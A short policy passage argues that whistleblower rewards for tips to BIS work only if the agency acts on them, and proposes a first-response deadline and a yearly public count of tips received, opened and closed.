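Rewards also work only if BIS acts on the tips it receives. Insiders won't risk their careers to send tips that sit unread for years. A deadline for a first response and a yearly public count of tips received, opened and closed would at least show whether BIS was reading them.
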